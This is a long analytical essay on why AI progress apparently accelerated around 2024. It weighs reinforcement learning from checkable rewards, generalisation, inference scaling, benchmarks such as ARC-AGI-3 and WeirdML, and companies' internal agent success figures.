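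Such generalisation could come from stronger base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not trained further. A base model that handles dates better will make fewer mistakes in travel bookings, payrolls and server logs. The generalisation could also come from reinforcement learning, if practice on checkable tasks teaches habits that help with almost any task, such as checking results, backing out of a wrong approach and persisting with long tasks. Companies often change the base model and the later training together, so comparing their releases rarely separates the two effects. Most published experiments keep the base model fixed and measure what reinforcement learning adds.

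### What pass@k measures

The usual measure in these experiments is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. At large k, pass@k therefore shows which problems a model can solve at all, while pass@1 is its accuracy on a single attempt.

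Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems in 5% of attempts, which gives it a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@256 of practically 100%. If after training it solves eight of the problems every time and the other two never, its pass@1 rises to 80% but its pass@256 falls to 80%. The trained model is far more useful, but it can't solve any problem that the base model couldn't.

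Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
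| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning almost tripled the model's accuracy on single attempts, but the share of problems it could solve given many attempts fell by 5 percentage points. If the base model does as well as the trained model when given enough attempts, it could already produce the solutions, and reinforcement learning mainly made them more frequent.

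Other checks gave the same result. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 at least once, while the base model solved the same 19 and four others. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it could solve in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They found valid reasoning for 24 of 25, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain its success. By contrast, a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's worked solutions scored well above its base model even at large k. Imitating a stronger model can therefore enable a model to solve new problems.

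Even if reinforcement learning can only draw out abilities the base model already has, it could still raise ordinary accuracy for a long time. With each of six training algorithms, pass@1 (the success rate with one attempt per problem) on the 821 test problems stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts).

### Evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability

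Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They rewrote Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots by their coloured tape, as a small programming language that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. On one type of puzzle, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the problems in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because there were no successful attempts to reinforce.

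Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the share of tests a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. The success rate then rose sharply, and the trained model solved every test problem. The same partial rewards failed to get training started on a harder type of puzzle.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can also gain new abilities while its pass@256 falls. Training typically involves only 8 or 16 attempts at each problem. If a model succeeds once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100%. More training on the problem can't raise that figure much, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can leave the model unable to solve other problems.

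After Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, it could solve some problems that it had previously failed 256 times, but it could no longer solve a larger number of others. Some of the gains may be luck, since a model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts will still fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. In their other, more convincing experiment, they trained the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would have provided no training signal on those problems, but their version penalised failed attempts directly.

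*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains with help from a teacher model. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points when the models went through three rounds of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, with each round's fine-tuning using the teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability. Since the teacher supplied the new solutions, this is better evidence that reinforcement learning can build on new ability than that it can create it.

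*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. Training first strengthens the solutions a model already prefers, which narrows the range of solutions it produces. If training continues long enough, it may start to strengthen steps that were unlikely at first but turn out to work.

### The newest results

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026) gives the sceptics their broadest support so far. It compares 20 published models, each with the reasoning model it started from, at fixed limits on answer length. Yang divides the gains into three parts: finishing more answers within the limit, being right more often among finished answers, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part subtracts problems that only the starting model solved, so that luck roughly cancels out.

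On physics problems, with each model held to its training length limit, the average gains were 1.7 points from finishing within the limit, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from newly solved problems. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four test sets. ProRL v2, one of the 20 models, came from a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, and its whole gain in physics came from finishing within the limit.

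Yang also looked for the step that made the trained model's solution right where the starting model's was wrong. In a sample of problems that the starting model sometimes solved, AI readers identified 26 such steps. The starting model had written all of them in other attempts, and in 17 cases its wrong answers included the step but did not follow it through.

Studies of what happens inside the models are less conclusive. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with 1 billion parameters through training and used simple classifiers to look in its internal activity for signs that it had detected planted reasoning errors. The signs were about equally clear throughout, but the model's accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there may have been little change to find. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR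 for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end.

On long tasks, old and new abilities become harder to tell apart. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a model can solve previously unsolvable problems just by carrying out familiar steps more reliably. At 70% accuracy per step, a model solves a 20-step problem in 0.08% of attempts and usually fails all of 256 attempts, while at 95% it succeeds about a third of the time. Higher accuracy per step doesn't guarantee this gain, because models that do well on each part of a problem can still do badly on long chains of reasoning, as *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) notes.

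Both sides agree that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable. It shortens the tail of failures only if it also makes them more reliable on tasks outside the training set.

### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Yang's results suggest that reliability gains from training in one subject carry over to others, at least closely related ones. All 20 models had trained on competition mathematics. Where developers had published the training mix, physics made up no more than about 1% of it, except for ProRL v2. Yet reliability in physics rose in all 16 models whose starting versions already finished nearly all their answers, by an average of 3.2 points. Generalisation doesn't require new ability in Yang's sense, and these models seem to have improved without it. But physics problems involve a lot of mathematics, so this is a fairly easy test of generalisation.

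Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on correct examples, and changed the rules after training. In a card game, the model had to reach 24 by combining the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. An open model with 11 billion parameters got these results under the new rules:

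| | Before | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, with images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |

The navigation figures are the share of correct steps. Fine-tuning on examples left the model almost unable to navigate under the new rules, while reinforcement learning improved its navigation. If developers fixed most failures with examples before 2024 and increasingly with reinforcement learning afterwards, fixes would have started to generalise further at about the right time to explain the 2024 break.

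The gains in the card game were small, though, and the model first needed some fine-tuning on examples to produce answers in a consistent format. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to narrow the gap with reinforcement learning, so part of reinforcement learning's advantage may come from its data.

Training on practical tasks has also improved performance on other tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion parameters improved on all 12 benchmarks in the study after training on records of long jobs in a command-line terminal. Its pass rate on AutomationBench, a test of automating business processes, rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. In *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems produced smaller gains, raising two models' average scores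 across five outside benchmarks by 2.6 and 3.1 points.

Sun and colleagues measured how quickly such gains fade as tasks become less familiar. They trained a model on basic versions of six programming tasks, all of which involved simulating bouncing balls, and then varied the tests:

| Test | Programs that passed every check |
|---|---|
| Basic versions, as in training | 70 to 85% |
| Easy versions | 50 to 75% |
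| Medium versions | 15 to 50% |
| Hard versions | under 10% |
| New combinations of practised skills | 60 to 70% |
| Qualitatively new kinds of motion | near 0% |

Before training, the model had almost never succeeded on the new combinations. Its success on them after training is what a shorter tail of failures would look like, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of skills. The last row shows the limit of this generalisation. Transfer between the Manufactoria puzzles was also selective. Practice on matching colour patterns prepared the model for the target puzzles, which also involved colour patterns, but practice on equally hard number puzzles did not.

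The evidence that models learn general habits such as backtracking is weaker. In a training run by Yang, reinforcement learning halved the number of words like "wait" and "actually" in an 8-billion-parameter model's solutions, while its reliability stayed the same on problems it finished both before and after training. The model could already reconsider its steps, and seems to have learned to do so less wastefully. Yue and colleagues also cite several studies in which base models showed reflective behaviour before any reinforcement learning. Pretraining may therefore supply many of these habits, and later training may teach the model when to use them.

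### ARC-AGI-3

Most of these experiments used small models, but ARC-AGI-3 tests leading models on games they have not seen before. An AI agent gets no instructions and has to explore each game, work out its rules and goals, and plan its moves, as Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the benchmark's games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's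 mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up. That method could work in many unfamiliar settings, so the result is some of the best evidence that frontier models now generalise better.

The size of the jump is harder to interpret, because scores depend heavily on how much information a model retains between moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none". This suggests that retaining information between moves mattered more than long reasoning at each move.

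Earlier models may therefore have been better at new games than their scores implied. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the standard harness, but OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that it also beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. Although OpenAI has an interest in making its older model look good, the example suggests that some of this ability came before Astra.

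Training on similar games could explain part of the rise. The games used for scoring are private, but the demonstration games are public, and six months is long enough for a company to build many games in the same style and train a model on them. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did this, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its earlier benchmarks, concluded that the reasoning of frontier models still depended on how well their knowledge covered a task, and that this had led to new forms of contamination. If Astra was trained on similar games, it may have learned to explore and infer rules in games without becoming equally good at other unfamiliar tasks, such as finding its way around a new company's files.

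The speed of the rise also suggests that something specific to this benchmark contributed. Under the ECI's formula, a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% on a test that separated models as sharply as the original ARC-AGI would take a gain of about 28 points in general ability, or two years of progress at the recent pace, but this rise took six months. ARC-AGI-3 may separate models more sharply than the original did, Astra may have improved unusually fast at this kind of task, or developers may have trained for the benchmark.

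These results are from 2026 and the benchmark did not exist in 2024, so they can't show that better generalisation caused the 2024 break.

### The sceptical case: skills trained in one by one

AI companies' spending on training environments gives a reason to doubt that their models generalise well. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of firms building environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People can learn new software on the job, and he argues that if models could soon do the same, building in these skills beforehand would be pointless. He infers that the companies expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

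Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses the point, because it isn't worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. Most jobs consist of many such tasks, which vary between workplaces and from day to day. In terms of the failure-mode model, he is describing a very long tail.

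He considers the reply that teaching a model a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers and terminals, but says that people who make this argument underestimate how much of most jobs depends on knowledge specific to one company.

A comment on his essay gives a better reply. Pretraining on a huge variety of text gave models a general understanding of the world, and training in enough different environments might give them a general ability to act in it. A model could then enter a new situation, work out what to do and keep notes as it went. Astra's approach to ARC-AGI-3 fits this account quite well, and so does the earlier finding that adding new environments improves a model more than adding attempts at the same tasks.

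The commenter also suggests that large groups of AI agents could find their own weaknesses, build environments to correct them and train on the results. That might make models more capable just as quickly, but it would be an extreme case of fixing weaknesses faster and would not require models to generalise better.

The companies' spending is also weaker evidence against better generalisation than it appears. Buying a spreadsheet environment makes sense whenever training directly on spreadsheets works better than waiting for other training to improve the same skills, even if other training now improves them much more than it did in 2023. Dwarkesh Patel's argument shows that the tail of failures is still long, but this explanation of the speed-up depends on whether the tail has become shorter.

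### How to tell better generalisation from faster fixing

The two explanations make different predictions about failures that nobody targeted. Suppose a model has 1,000 recurring failures of equal importance. Before its next release, the developer builds environments or writes training examples for some of them:

| | Targeted | Targeted and gone | Not targeted | Not targeted but gone | Total gone |
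|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 100 | 80 (80%) | 900 | 45 (5%) | 125 |
| Faster fixing | 200 | 160 (80%) | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 |
| Better generalisation | 100 | 80 (80%) | 900 | 120 (13%) | 200 |

The total is the same in both cases, but untargeted failures disappear at different rates. If they disappeared almost as often as targeted ones, most progress would come from generalisation. For generalisation to explain the speed-up, the rate for untargeted failures must also have risen relative to the rate for targeted ones, so the test would have to include releases from before 2024.

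Yang's data allow a crude version of the comparison for recent models. Where the starting model usually finished its answers, reliability rose by about 8 points in competition mathematics, which the developers had targeted, and by about 3 points in physics, which most of them had not. The figures come from slightly different groups and calculations, and the test sets differ in difficulty. Still, the spillover into a neighbouring subject appears to have been substantial, though much smaller than the direct gain. There is no comparable figure for older training methods.

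In a proper test, researchers would compare targeted and untargeted failures that occur equally often, because developers tend to target the most common ones. They would also give both releases many attempts at each task, because a model can fail once and later pass by luck, which would look like generalisation. They should define the kinds of failure before seeing the results, because "does not check its work" covers far more tasks than "does not run the unit tests". To separate the effect of habits learned in reinforcement learning from that of a stronger base model, they could compare two releases built on the same base, such as Cursor's Composer 1 and Composer 1.5.

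The main obstacle for outsiders is that they don't know what a developer targeted. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) notes that many companies release only the finished model and keep its base version and training tasks secret. It also finds that, after reinforcement learning, a model's answers to a question it practised on resemble one another more than its answers to a new question do. Outsiders could use that difference to guess whether a particular question was in the training set, but not to reconstruct the full list of targets. Developers already have that list and the older models, so they could run the test themselves.

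## Where progress sped up and where it did not

If training on checkable rewards caused the speed-up, progress should have sped up mainly in mathematics, programming and other fields where a program can check the results, and much less in writing, negotiation or deciding which experiment to run. If better generalisation caused it, progress should have sped up almost everywhere, even in fields where nobody built training environments.

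The test depends on how the pace changed within each field. Models may be better at programming than at writing, and may have improved at it faster for years, without any change of pace in 2024. Detecting a change requires results from well before and well after 2024, all scored the same way, and few fields have them.

### WeirdML, a checkable test without a speed-up

Of the four measures Epoch AI examined, only WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. The benchmark tests whether a language model can do machine learning on unfamiliar data. According to *WeirdML*, the benchmark's page, the model must understand the data and the problem, then come up with a suitable design and training set-up for a machine-learning program. Some of the 17 tasks require expanding a small data set by altering its examples, while others require combining information from many parts of the input.

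*Introducing the WeirdML Benchmark* describes the original procedure. The model writes a program, and an automated system runs it in an isolated container on one graphics card for at most ten minutes. The system then returns the program's output and its accuracy on the test data, and the model submits a revised version. The model gets five submissions in total. It can't run its own experiments between submissions or use other tools.

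The WeirdML result counts against the simplest version of the RLVR explanation. WeirdML's programming tasks are scored by a program, so it should have been among the first tests to benefit. If Epoch AI is right that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions, a checkable answer is not enough to speed up progress, which happens only where developers train models on similar work under similar conditions. That would also limit how much generalisation can explain, because a model that had learned to work more carefully in general should do better on strange data even with five attempts.

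The lack of tools could also matter because WeirdML would miss any gains from harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, which let a model read files, run commands and correct itself. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement in AI programming between April and December 2025 came from such harnesses.

*Agentic WeirdML* removes part of the restriction but keeps the limit of five submissions. It gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 17 tasks inside their companies' own harnesses, with access to the training data, a graphics card, and 20 million tokens per task for exploring and testing. Because the scoring is the same, the comparison can show how much tools add for these two models. Testing Epoch AI's explanation would also require running models from 2023 and 2024, since the explanation predicts a steeper trend with tools than without.

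WeirdML V2 gives only a weak reason to doubt that the speed-up reached all programming, because its baseline from before reasoning models covers only about a year. Near the middle of the scale, the ECI's curve for WeirdML predicts a rise of about 27 percentage points a year at the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, and about 12 at the older pace of 6. If the scores at each end of the baseline year are uncertain by 5 percentage points, the rise between them is uncertain by about 7, which is about half the expected difference of 15.

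### Mathematics, cyber security and general knowledge

Mathematics fits the RLVR prediction best, given how much faster reasoning models improved on Epoch AI's mathematics index. The index combines results on individual questions from several benchmarks, including MATH Level 5, a mock version of the AIME school competition, and FrontierMath, whose hardest problems are at research level. This range of difficulty lets one scale cover both weak and strong models. But longer reasoning also helps most on problems of this kind, so these results can't show whether the gain came from RLVR or from the extra computation per answer.

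Cyber security tasks are also easy to check, because many require finding a hidden piece of text that proves the break-in succeeded. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

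That pace is slower than the 196-day doubling time METR found over its full series, though the two sets of tasks differ too much for a close comparison. The estimate is also out of date, because AISI's cyber results had moved above their earlier trend by May 2026. Faster doubling in 2026 broadly fits the RLVR prediction, but it came too late to be much evidence about 2024. The rise in apprentice-level success begins in early 2024, which leaves almost no earlier period to compare it with.

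Tests of general knowledge have a longer history. MMLU, a benchmark from 2020, asks about subjects such as history, genetics and international law. A program can mark the answers, but most of the questions depend on knowledge from pretraining, so RLVR should add less than it does in mathematics. The newsletter Understanding AI gives these scores:

| | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32.4% |
| GPT-3 | 43.9% |
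| GPT-4 | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% |

About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. The series covers the right years, but the best models were already close to that limit by 2024, so their scores can't show whether their knowledge was growing faster.

### Work that is harder to check

METR's original study partly compares tidy and untidy tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for "messiness", which includes limited resources, a changing environment and mistakes that can't be undone. Models did much worse on messy tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the study's main result because those tasks are closer to real software work.

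Despite the low success rate on the messier half of the tasks, Kwa and colleagues found no sign that models were improving much more slowly there or had stopped improving. This is some evidence that progress extends beyond tidy problems, but it is limited because a program scores the messy tasks too. The data also end in early 2025, a few months after the first reasoning models, so they show little about whether the pace on messy work changed in 2024.

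Writing and open-ended research are harder for a program to mark. Epoch AI says it would like to add benchmarks outside mathematics and programming, but none of its four measures covers either area. It is also hard to keep the marking of writing consistent over time. Readers who have grown used to good AI prose may give a 2026 essay the same mark they gave a worse one in 2023, which would make steady improvement look like no improvement.

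AISI found that models had far surpassed PhD-level experts on some specialised knowledge in chemistry and biology. This result measures the level they had reached, but doesn't show whether they were improving faster than before.

### What happens inside the companies

The most detailed figures on everyday work come from AI companies that track how often their own agents succeed. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. He puts the 80% time horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. For comparison, he estimates METR-style horizons from the ECI, using the rule that five points double the horizon. The resulting estimates are roughly six hours, or 41 times Google's real-work horizon, and nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's.

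Naam's figure for OpenAI is already generous, because he raised it to allow for ambiguously described or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolating METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's own account is more favourable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which came out in September, used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. A sequel with the same main title followed in November and gave these estimates:

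| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both accounts can be right, because they look at different parts of the success curve. A rough calculation treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draws METR's kind of logistic curve through the two success rates for each month:

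| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon barely grew, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon doubled about 1.4 times in seven months. Over the same period, Epoch AI's trend of 14 ECI points a year predicts 1.6 doublings, and METR's doubling time of 89 days predicts 2.4. OpenAI's own version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That pace predicts 1.9 doublings. Measured by the 50% horizon, success on real tasks has grown somewhat more slowly than benchmarks suggest.

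The 80% figures in the table are less reliable than the 50% ones because they extrapolate a curve from tasks of several hours down to 15 minutes. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would change by only 8 minutes. Success rates on short tasks would give a more reliable estimate.

Google's data cover a single period, as Naam acknowledges, so they can't show a rate of growth. The company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), supports his view of the present level. It finds no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, and says people remain involved even where AI has taken over some parts of the work.

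### Which kinds of work agents do well

OpenAI also breaks its figures down by type of work, which bears more directly on the RLVR prediction. The table's rates for particular tasks come from OpenAI and iXBT, and its rates for broader categories between August and October come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| | Success rate |
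|---|---|
| **Particular tasks** | |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |
| **Broad categories** | |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |

The order of the table is almost the reverse of what we would expect if checkable rewards determined where agents succeed, which would put programming near the top and communication near the bottom. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ in difficulty. A status report may take a few minutes, while code that serves a model to millions of users has to work with a large existing system. Judges may also accept an adequate summary more readily than a program that almost works.

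The table therefore doesn't refute the RLVR explanation, which predicts a faster rise in programming but not which work is easiest. Monthly rates for each kind of work, on tasks of similar difficulty, would be a much better test. OpenAI could probably produce these rates for 2026, but its agents did too little of this work in 2023 to allow a comparison with the period before the break.

Researchers' comments suggest that judgement has lagged behind. OpenAI's staff complained that agents produced low-quality output and were poor at judging which research ideas were worth pursuing, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). It is hard to build a training environment for choosing a research direction, because the result may take months to appear and depends on more than the choice itself. The complaints fit the RLVR prediction,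 but they describe only agents' current abilities, and earlier models may have been worse.

### Why workplace and benchmark results differ

Real tasks differ from METR's in ways that would lower success at any given length. METR gives an agent a complete description and a defined goal, while a researcher may leave out something that every colleague knows. The human times may also differ. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, that difference would shrink Naam's gap from 33 times to between 2 and 7 times. Naam mentions this problem but thinks the gap is too large for it to explain.

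A constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam also claims that the gap is widening. The longer tasks in METR's November update may not close the gap, because longer tasks aren't necessarily messier.

Human help complicates the comparison further. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention, while the November figures cover tasks that agents completed on their own. For example, if agents succeed on 60% of tasks but need help with half of those, their unaided success rate is 30%. A researcher may step in because the agent has made a mistake or because the first instructions were unclear. Benchmarks seldom include unclear instructions, and having to clarify them is weak evidence about the agent's ability.

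OpenAI's September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Many of these were probably open-ended, since it can take weeks to find out whether an idea was good. Even these workplace figures may therefore overrepresent work with clear results.

The choice of tasks can hide improvement, because people hand over harder work as agents get better. For example:

| | Share of tasks, March | Success, March | Share of tasks, October | Success, October |
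|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 80% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Difficult tasks | 20% | 5% | 60% | 20% |
| All tasks | 100% | 25% | 100% | 36% |

Success doubles on routine tasks and quadruples on difficult ones, but the overall rate rises by less than half because a larger share of the tasks are difficult. Grouping tasks by how long they take humans removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work.

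The bias can also raise the success rate without any improvement in the model, because researchers learn what agents are good at and stop assigning tasks that agents usually fail. The Rundown AI names better choices about what to delegate as a possible cause of the rise between March and October. OpenAI could separate this effect from model improvement by giving old and new models the same sample of past tasks.

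Such a sample could also fill a larger gap in the evidence. OpenAI's monthly figures begin in January 2026, more than a year after the 2024 break. Running models from 2023 to 2025 on the same real tasks would show whether progress on those tasks also sped up in 2024.

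## More compute and better data

Developers may also have improved their models faster by using more computation for each answer, larger training runs or better training data. All of these were growing before 2024, and steady growth produces a steady trend. To explain the break, at least one of them would have had to start growing faster in about 2024, or start improving models more for the same amount of growth.

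### How longer reasoning raises scores

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes. It can therefore do far more computation on a hard problem if it writes 10,000 tokens before answering than if it answers immediately, and it can build on the results it has already written down.

Each further gain takes more compute than the one before. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), plotted the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, against the length of its answers. Every doubling in length added about the same number of points. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that scores level off past a certain number of tokens for models from every period it covers.

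Extra reasoning can even lower performance. On a test of plausible-sounding nonsense questions, GPT-5.5 pushed back about 45% of the time, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which thinks for longer, did so only about 35% of the time, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026).

Ord wanted to know how much of the gain from reasoning models came from training and how much from longer answers. He assumed that Anthropic had built Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From his trend line he read off what the newer model would score if its answers were as short as the older model's. The difference between that figure and the older model's actual score is the gain from training, and the rest comes from length:

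| | Gain from training | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers had up to 30 times as many tokens, so they cost about 30 times as much. The last row probably overstates the share from length, because a straight trend line can't be right near 0% or 100%. Ord says that with any S-shaped curve, length still contributes more than training.

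### The compute-equivalent gain

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier used the same pair of models and found a more even split. They measured the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one's score. The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of a family of models without reasoning training, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
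2. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
3. Divide that amount by the compute that went into the model without reasoning training.

For o1 and GPT-4o, the result on GPQA Diamond was about 9. Across mathematics and science benchmarks and both companies' models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg think this gain may be larger than the one from the transformer architecture, at least on these tests.

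Users can switch off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, which makes it possible to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. With extended thinking off, the model achieved about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the full gain were tenfold, training would contribute a factor of about 3 and longer thinking another factor of about 3.

Even with extended thinking off, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Part of the apparent gain from training therefore came from longer output, which Ord's method corrects for. MIRI's figures also suggest that length accounts for a larger share of the gain. They imply that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to do equally well. Extended thinking multiplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output by 10 to 20. At that rate, this is equivalent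 to 5 to 8 times as much training compute, or roughly 70 to 90% of a tenfold gain on a logarithmic scale.

The split is only rough, though, because the two explanations overlap. RLVR works partly through longer reasoning, and Ord agrees that reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of such long answers.

### One jump or a steeper trend?

A tenfold gain is about the right size to explain the jump in the ECI. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest models had grown 4.5-fold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year. Together, these raise effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) 13.5-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals about ten and a half months of progress. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models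 started about nine months ahead of the line for other models.

The close match is partly luck, since a gain of 100 would equal 21 months and a gain of 1 would equal zero. The estimate also covers only mathematics and science. Ho and Berg found almost no benefit on GeoBench or on a test of creative writing, although only about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed no improvement.

Longer reasoning explains the jump much better than it explains the faster progress that followed. Since the jump, reasoning models have improved about 8 points a year faster than the older trend. If the whole jump of nearly 5 points came from using 30 times as many tokens, answers would have to become more than 200 times longer every year to produce that extra gain from length alone.

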